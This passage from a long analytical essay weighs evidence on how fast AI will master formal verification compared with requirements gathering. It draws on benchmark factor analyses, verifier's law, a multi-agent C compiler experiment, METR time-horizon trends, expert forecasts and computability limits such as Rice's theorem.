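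Correlations also rise when a table covers models from a long period. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have both larger feet and more practice at reading. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed this effect by measuring each model's score relative to the trend for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% across 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu's equivalent adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error is wide enough that the share may not have fallen at all. In both studies, a large common factor remains among models of similar age.

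After Krakauer subtracted the common component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model add up to almost zero. If the remainders also vary by about the same amount, their average correlation must be close to −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. He also reports that the common component weakened to 64% once models began to reason at length before answering, but this figure comes from only four models.

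A bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. A leaderboard mostly contains tests that somebody can run cheaply on every new model, and none of Zhu's twelve tests whether a model can interview a client or decide which product is worth building. The number of factors found depends on this choice and on the rule for counting them. Zhu's rule supports only one, whereas Maimon and colleagues, with 44 benchmarks and a looser rule, found eight. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a small, borderline second one, which separates models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

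The ability to find out requirements may be only weakly related to the common factor. In the simulated interviews described earlier, DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered four times as many missing requirements as Claude Opus 4.5, which was generally the stronger coding model. The ranking might not hold with real clients. To settle the question, someone would have to add a good test of requirements work to a table like Zhu's.

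### Difficulty for people and for machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, people see and move without noticing how much work is involved. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is much more recent and feels hard because people are bad at it.

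Formal proof resembles draughts in that the rules are fixed and all the relevant information is available. But Moravec was writing about machines very different from language models, which also converse and explain things easily. pron's premise relies on ranking tasks by how hard they are for people. Moravec's observation is a historical case in which that ranking was close to the reverse of the ranking for machines, but it doesn't show that requirements will be hard for AI.

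Current systems are also uneven. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measurement beyond software and research, and found similar exponential growth in other domains but different horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

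In a 2025 example from Epoch AI, people completed about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, and typically needed under two minutes for each. The best AI systems completed a little over 40%, so their 50% horizon on these tasks was probably no more than a couple of minutes, even though the same kind of system could find information in texts that would take a person days to read. Those scores are old, and this gap may have closed.

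In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a more recent example from a 2026 talk by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and Tesla. Models that are extremely good at code and mathematics could still give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The question leaves out that the car has to be there, because this is obvious to a person. A single puzzle proves little, but requirements consist largely of facts that people leave out for the same reason. At the clinic, for example, nobody would think to say that a patient who has died should come off the waiting list.

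METR compares models with people who have little background knowledge of the task, such as new hires or outside contractors. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a day's work by someone who knows the clinic as well as its receptionist does.

### Progress where answers can be checked

The leading explanation for this unevenness is that AI improves fastest where a machine can check its answers. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this "verifier's law". Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

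- everyone agrees which solutions are good
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them

In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy gave a similar account in terms of practice. An AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for the good ones. He expected AI to improve rapidly at such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts. In the part of the post reproduced by MarketNews, he described creative and strategic tasks as lagging behind, along with tasks that combine knowledge of the real world with context and common sense.

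Neither of them discusses the chain of work from choosing a product to judging it, but their conditions imply a prediction for each task:

| Task | What can grade an attempt | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to build | The results after months of use, mixed up with everything else that changed | Slow |
| Gather requirements | People who know the need, or a list of hidden requirements written for practice | Slow with real clients, faster on the kinds of gap in such lists |
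| Write the specification | Existing code, if there is any; otherwise people's judgements of examples | Fast for copying a system, slow for a new one |
| Write the program | Tests, usually within minutes | Fast, for everything the tests cover |
| Prove it | A proof checker | Fastest |
| Judge whether the result serves its purpose | Records of what happened, and people's opinions of it | Slow |

Proving meets Wei's first four conditions almost perfectly. It fails the fifth, since a proof is either valid or not, but Wei notes that a developer can average the results over many problems. Choosing what to build fails nearly all five conditions. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test. If the clinic buys booking software and its waiting times fall, the cause might be the software, a mild winter or the new nurse.

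The predictions agree fairly well with the results in earlier sections. But some of those results were already known when Wei and Karpathy wrote, so they support the predictions less strongly than later results would.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore largely leave out the tasks that could contradict his law. He says training gets easier in proportion to how checkable a task is, but he gives no scale of checkability that could be used to test this.

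Conversation is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the law. Models became good at explaining, summarising and giving advice mostly by imitating human writing and learning from people's ratings, before developers trained them heavily on problems with checkable answers. pron thinks they are still better at conversation than at code. Karpathy allows for this, saying that tasks without checkable answers have to depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from other tasks, which he considers weaker methods.

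Wei also exaggerates how easy some checking is when he says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but would be unlikely to notice a security hole like the one in the clinic's create-account form.

People can make a task easier to check by preparing something to check the answers against. Trinh and colleagues did this for requirements when they removed details from complete tasks and rewarded a model for asking about them. A software company could go further and collect thousands of client interviews, along with the complaints that followed each product's release. A model could then practise on the interviews and be rewarded for every question that would have prevented a complaint. But the interviews wouldn't contain answers to questions nobody had asked, so someone would have to simulate the client's replies.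 Each new example would also take months to collect.

### From checkable tasks to the others

If practice at proofs also makes a model better at requirements work, that work doesn't need its own automatic check. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer mainly with mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures how far gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in more than 20 models trained to reason. Some of these tasks, such as coding and planning, require reasoning, while others, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, require little. Some of the models had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere.

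How well training carried over to other tasks depended largely on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else has written. Reinforcement learning rewards good solutions that the model writes itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone. Across model families and sizes, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks much better, while fine-tuned models often lost some abilities they already had.

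This favours pron to some extent, because developers also use proof checkers in reinforcement learning. A model trained on proofs need not become worse at talking to clients and may become better. But the other tasks in the study had answers that a benchmark could score, and following an instruction is different from noticing that it is incomplete. The models are also now more than a year old.

Zhu's table provides some indirect evidence from newer models. One of its four practical benchmarks, GDPval, covers professional work. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so its scores come from comparing models' answers, which is closer to a client's judgement than to a proof checker's. The 77% figure shows that scores on the practical benchmarks closely followed the others. This may be because skill carries over from checkable tasks, or because the companies that can afford to train their models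 on mathematics also train them on office work. The table covers only finished models, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

Nobody seems to have published a proper test of pron's premise. Such a test would train a copy of a model on nothing but formal proofs, then have both the original and the copy interview real clients. If the copy found many more of the missing requirements, that would be strong evidence for the premise.

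### The C compiler

Good checks may not be enough even for writing a program. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can execute. Few programs are easier to test than a C compiler, because large test suites already exist and other compilers produce correct output for comparison.

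In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families.

At first, the agents struggled to compile Linux. Because it is one enormous program, all 16 of them kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini then had GCC, an established C compiler, compile a random selection of the Linux files and Claude's compiler handle the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those to GCC as well. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

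In a later Hacker News discussion, pron called the project a failure. He argued that the agents had thousands of good tests written by people and still couldn't get the software to converge, because fixing one bug would create another. He considers a C compiler a serious task but far from an exceptionally difficult one. He also often sees agents write working code that they can't keep developing for long.

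Carlini's account largely confirms the facts. He says the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do, and that new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The code it generated was less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. Claude also couldn't make the code that starts Linux on some processors small enough. Its version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

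A simple model shows what convergence means here. Suppose that a program starts with N bugs and that each repair introduces b new ones on average. If b is below 1, the expected number of repairs before all the bugs are gone is

`N / (1 − b)`

With 1,000 bugs, the agents need 2,000 repairs if b is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the number of bugs doesn't fall on average, however long the agents work. A slightly better model or set of tests can therefore be enough to let a stalled project finish. Carlini improved the tests near the end by adding automatic checks that stopped new code from breaking old features.

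Carlini and pron mostly disagree about what the project was for. Carlini wanted to find out how far the model could go, and he had set several generations of Claude the same task. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any big project. Opus 4.6 compiled Linux, so by Carlini's measure the project succeeded. pron judges the compiler as software that somebody would have to maintain, and Carlini agrees that it cannot yet replace a real one. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code, according to Willison (2026), but concluded that automating the writing of code makes design and stewardship more important.

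The case partly supports and partly weakens pron's larger argument. He uses it to show that agents are worse at programming than their admirers think, but it also shows one system doing something hard and then failing at work that sounds easier, such as adding a feature without breaking another. The checkability explanation can account for this, because a test suite checks whether a compiler gives the right output now, not whether its code will be easy to change later. Keles makes the general point that machine checks cover only the facts a person chose to state, and that two people would probably not write the same tests for the same system.

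The agents also had more human help than Carlini's phrase "without active human intervention" might suggest. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the environment, and designed new tests when he saw what Claude was getting wrong. By the standard set out earlier, the project was guided work. The models he used are now several generations old, and someone who repeated the project with late-2026 models might well get a compiler that converges. A formal proof would also expose any change that broke a proved property, though the code might still be hard to change.

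### Whether AI could invent a proof checker

pron says that building a proof assistant is much easier than verifying a substantial program with one. If so, an AI that uses a proof checker well should also be able to invent one.

In con-leche, Claude both wrote a checker and proved it consistent, as pron would expect. But an expert supervised the work closely, so the case doesn't show that an AI could build a checker alone.

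Claude did not have to invent the logic either. Lean's developers had already defined what counts as a valid step, and Claude's program had to match the answers of their working kernel. Mathlib supplied a huge collection of proofs that the new checker should accept, and the false proof of July 2026 is an example of one it should reject. The project resembled the C compiler in this way, with Lean's kernel in the role of GCC, and the proof of consistency was an even stronger check than Carlini's tests. Building another checker for an existing logic is therefore a task we would expect AI to do early if the checkability explanation is right, and success at it is little evidence of how well AI can handle requirements.

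Inventing a proof assistant means choosing its logic and the language in which people write proofs. A machine could help with part of this, for example by searching a proposed logic for contradictions. But a consistent logic can still be so awkward that nobody wants to use it. Mathematicians would have to write proofs in the new system for some time before anyone knew whether the design was good. No AI system appears to have produced a proof assistant that mathematicians have adopted.

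## Forecasting the boundary and how past forecasts did

Even if AI learns to prove programs correct before it learns what people need, a clinic can't infer from that order alone how many years will separate the two. Forecasters usually get dates by extending a trend or asking experts. Both methods have been used long enough that some of their predictions about mathematics and programming have come true or failed.

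### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% horizon is the human completion time of tasks it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

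METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. Write t for the time a task takes a person and h for the model's 50% horizon. The curve can then take the form

`log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)`

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Each halving of the task's length adds b to the log-odds.

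The two horizons that METR publishes can be far apart. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 first scored 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so b was about 0.57. This low value means success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 still failed one in five tasks that took a person less than half an hour. If we extend the same curve to 99%, the horizon shrinks to about 29 seconds.

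That last figure only illustrates the shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If they do, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about eight doublings after the 50% horizon does. METR has reported doubling times of 89 days and 196 days for different periods, which would make that delay about two years or more than four years, respectively.

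A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes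 METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The choice of tasks affects the trend too. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The starting date matters even more. Suppose that a forecaster wants to know when a model will have a 50% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, was 4.9 doublings short of that:

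| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time from Opus 4.5 to a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.6 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

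Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from crossing this easy range.

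In November METR published new measurements of AI capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

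Designing a test resembles writing a specification, because both require deciding what counts as success. At designing tests, the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". This is progress, but a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### An illustrative forecast for specifications

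A forecaster who cares about specifications could test each new model on a fixed set of specification tasks and extend the success rate. Extending the percentage in a straight line would eventually take it past 100%, so it is better to extend the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Then

`years needed = (log-odds of target − log-odds now) / rise per year`

Suppose, purely for illustration, that success stands at 10%, where the log-odds are −2.20:

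| Target | Log-odds of target | Years if log-odds rise by 1.5 a year | Years if they rise by 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

Raising the target from 80% to 99% nearly doubles the wait. The right target depends on who will catch the mistakes. The clinic might accept 80% for drafts that the receptionist tests against real patients, but a hospital would want far more than 99% for drug doses if nobody reviewed the specification.

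The slope is hard to measure. If last year's best model succeeded on 5 of 200 tasks and this year's on 20, the log-odds rose by about 1.5, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from 0.47 to 2.47. Reaching 80% success could then take anywhere from 1.5 to 7.7 years, and reaching 99% could take 2.8 to 14.6. These ranges allow only for chance in the two test results and assume that the slope stays the same. The success rate might also stop rising. If one request in 20 leaves out a fact the model cannot find out, it can never get more than 95% of the specifications right.

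OpenAI's figures for research tasks suggest that slopes of this size are realistic. In November it estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, a rise in log-odds of about 1.8 a year. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, or about 2.2 a year. If the first trend continued, the agents would reach 80% on the shorter tasks in less than a year and 99% in about two years and eight months. The average covers very different kinds of work, though. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

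### Trends outside the benchmark

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are so artificial, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with companies' records of their own work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

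Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth of the time, which would leave a threefold or fourfold gap to be explained by messier work. A constant factor like that wouldn't change the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. This slowdown is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, though four months is too short a period to support a new forecast.

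Trends can also speed up. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted only about half of the following year's progress. Outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

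### Asking experts

Experts can take account of things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026:

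| Question | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year in which most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The third question requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It would have to beat most verification specialists and most product managers. The experts expect about 20 years between an AI that handles an eight-hour software task fairly reliably and one that can do almost everything. This loosely supports Kleppmann's assumption that people will still do part of the work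 for a long time. But eight-hour software tasks aren't large proofs, and the last obstacle to general intelligence could be some profession unrelated to software.

The experts are also very uncertain, giving a 25% chance of general intelligence by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The question asks them to predict what a panel will think, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic known as titotal pointed out an error in how it presented a question that relied on such predictions.

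Prediction markets have similar problems with wording. Participants forecast whether the literal terms of a question will be met, so a market on "AI that verifies software" could pay out if an AI verified a sorting routine. The trials proposed earlier, with locked specifications and independent judges, would give participants a clearer outcome to forecast, if someone funded them.

### How earlier forecasts did

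The Institute's earlier surveys include probabilities for mathematical results that have since happened. A simple way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score:

`(probability given − outcome)²`

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a confident mistake scores close to 1.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a forecasting tournament. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the domain experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). This gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Events with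 a probability of 2.3% do occasionally happen, so one result isn't enough to show that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert in a later survey by the Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems. If the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 counts, the forecast was on the right side of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.16. But it probably put the event too late, since a 60% chance over 15 years works out to a constant chance of about 6% a year, and the proof came almost immediately.

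Forecasters have also expected too much too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, projected that AI would solve 85% of the programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. The commenter Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which was about half the expected gain. Another commenter, β-redex, read the scenario's chart as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the longest was still an hour and a half.

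The panel began answering the Institute's survey on 20 April. On 8 May, less than three weeks later, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This one result already covered about five-sixths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year, so the forecasting error had changed direction.

Progress was faster than METR's trend predicted. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 3.3 hours a year later, but the lower bound of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

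| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters (2022) | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, experts (2022) | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Time horizon in early 2026, seven-month doubling | About 3.3 hours | About 12 hours, interval 5 to 66 | Too slow |
| SWE-bench in August 2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | About 75% | Too fast |
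| 80% time horizon at the end of 2025, *AI 2027* | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Too fast |

These few cases can't establish an error rate, partly because people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed. They suggest that no simple correction, such as shifting every date in the same direction, would have worked. Tournament participants expected success in mathematics later than it came, while *AI 2027*, a fast scenario, predicted more progress in software than occurred. *AI 2027* can't be given a Brier score because it described one possible future without assigning a probability to each milestone.

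FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems with answers that a program can check, shows how quickly a low score can stop being informative. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

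If we treat the two sets as comparable, the log-odds rose by about 5.7 a year, almost twice the faster slope in the specification example. Someone who had assumed a rise of 1.5 a year would have expected scores to reach 80% in mid-2028. But the sets aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction of errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of the benchmark. Faulty answers can lower scores, so a forecast about the original set might have failed even if it correctly predicted the models' ability.

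The clinic therefore has reason to distrust a low score as a sign that AI will need people for many years. AI can go from 5% on a task to almost 100% in about a year, at least when a machine can check the answers. Nobody has seen a comparable rise on a test of finding out what real clients need, and the results from METR's open-ended tasks suggest slower progress there.

### Kleppmann's forecast after one year

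Kleppmann's forecast is hard to grade because he gave no probability or firm deadline and didn't define "mainstream". Proofs could become cheap without being widely used, so his predictions about cost and adoption need separate grades.

There is good evidence that proofs now take less work. Ochem's repair and Dalal's formalisation both took a fraction of the usual time, and agents have written Lean proofs far longer than any team could have written by hand in a few weeks. However, the savings are self-reported, and experts guided most of that work, including con-leche. So experts can now produce proofs with much less work, as Kleppmann predicted. The full automation he expects has not arrived, but he allowed a few years for it and only one has passed.

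Successful projects alone can't show whether formal methods have reached mainstream use. Most of the people behind the 2026 projects already worked in formal methods, so their results show only that verification has become easier for people who already wanted it. The results would look much the same whether 1% or 20% of other programmers had started writing specifications.

Measuring adoption would require counting the ordinary projects that use formal proofs. An annual survey could ask engineers who write medical-device software whether their latest release included a machine-checked proof. Researchers could also count how many of the thousand most widely used open-source packages have a nontrivial theorem proved about their current version. Downloads of Lean would be a poor substitute, because mathematicians use it too and a company running many AI agents may install it thousands of times.

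Kleppmann expected habits to change more slowly than the technology, so even a low count next year wouldn't refute his forecast. It will be hard to refute unless somebody adds a date. Suppose that by 2030 an agent can verify an ordinary program for a few dollars, but most makers of medical devices still don't ask for proofs. Cost would then no longer be a good explanation for the lack of demand, and jameslk's account, that programmers gave up long specifications because users kept changing their minds, would look more convincing.

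## What theory can and cannot say about the limit

Trends can't show that a task will stay out of AI's reach forever, but computer science can for a few tasks, including checking programs. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This limits every verifier, human or machine. There is no comparable theory for predicting whether a particular AI system can verify the clinic's software or work out what the staff need.

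### Limits on every verifier

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written `halts(M, x)`, which always answers correctly whether program M stops on input x. A programmer could then write:

```
contrary(M):
    if halts(M, M) then loop forever
    else stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. Either prediction is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

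Rice's theorem extends this result to almost everything people want to know about what a program computes. Take any property that depends only on the program's output for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Sorting the clinic's list correctly is an example. If a tool could always recognise programs that do this, we could give it the following one:

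```
run M on x and ignore the result
sort the list correctly
```

This program sorts every list if M stops on x, and otherwise never returns a list. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops on x, and no tool can determine that for every M and x.

Real computers have finite memory, so a model checker could in principle visit every state a program can reach. The obstacle is then the number of states. A system with n components that can each be in k states has up to kⁿ combinations:

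| Components with 4 states each | Combinations | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 20 | About 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 30 | About 1.2 quintillion | 36,500 years |

No method avoids this growth for every program, although some combinations are usually unreachable and model checkers can skip others. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay that collects such results, adds that in the worst case neither concise code nor division into modules makes verification feasible. According to HN Theater's listing, the essay grew out of a talk Ron Pressler gave in Rome in July 2016. Pressler's website uses the name pron, so he is probably the commenter who objected to Kleppmann's forecast.

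### People have the same limits

These theorems describe problems rather than particular tools. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer can carry out any computation that a physical process can. Brains are physical, so the same bounds would apply to people. The thesis is a conjecture, but Pressler notes that nobody has ever observed a person beating one of the bounds. He also points out that writing a proof by hand does not avoid the work of verification, because people must do whatever work the computer does not.

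Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that people will keep any part of the work. The experts who verified seL4 couldn't have verified every possible kernel either. To take over their job, AI only has to handle the kinds of program they could.

The theorems also rarely settle whether someone can verify a given program. Rice's theorem rules out a method that answers correctly for every program, but it allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" and a proof made for one program, such as the proof of insertion sort.

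*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a simple example of the first kind. A program repeatedly halves x if it is even and otherwise adds 1. Because x can be any whole number, the program has infinitely many states. But to check that the program halves only even numbers, a tool can track only whether x is even or odd, which leaves four states. This discards information, so the tool can no longer answer some questions about x.

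Even short programs can be extremely hard to verify. Pressler gives an example about ten lines long, which obviously stops because every loop counts down. The program takes an even number, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. Proving that it never crashes means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had been attempting for about 270 years when he wrote.

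Yet the theorems don't show which programs will stay unverified. For example, a programmer could write a similar search for a counterexample to the Riemann Hypothesis. Before November 2026, nobody could have proved that this search never finds one. Now a proof exists, although these theorems have not changed.

Most business software has nothing to do with famous conjectures, but it may still be hard to verify. Pressler's later essay, *People Don't Write Programs*, examines the usual argument that it must be easy. According to this argument, a person who writes a working program must have some idea of why it works, and that idea must be simple enough to turn into a proof.

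Pressler replies that no single person writes a large program. He puts average business software at about five million lines and estimates that a programmer on a good team thoroughly understands 5% to 10% of it. When she adds a feature, she relies mostly on her experience that large systems tend to be stable, changes tend to have local effects, and testing usually catches the rest. This works well enough to keep the software running, but it doesn't give her an argument that a machine could turn into a proof.

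The reply weakens the case for verifying old systems more than the case for verifying new ones. Pressler himself says that people who use deductive proofs develop the program and the proof together, often restricting the program to keep the proof manageable. Claude wrote con-leche with a proof in mind. If agents make it cheap to rewrite software, a company could replace a program that nobody understands with one designed for proof. It would still have to find out which of the old program's behaviours its customers rely on.

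### Guessing before complexity classes

In the Hacker News thread, pron compared forecasting AI's abilities to guessing, before anyone had discovered complexity classes, which problems computers can solve efficiently. A complexity class groups problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns founded the theory in 1965, almost thirty years after Turing's proof.

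P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n². NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but as far as anyone knows, some problems in NP are not in P.

Suppose the clinic has 40 shifts to fill, with three nurses available for each and rules about rest and holidays. A program can check a finished rota almost instantly, but there are 3⁴⁰ possible rotas, or about 12 quintillion. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid rota for every set of rules like these. Formal proofs are similar, because a checker reads a proof only once, while the number of candidate proofs multiplies with every symbol added.

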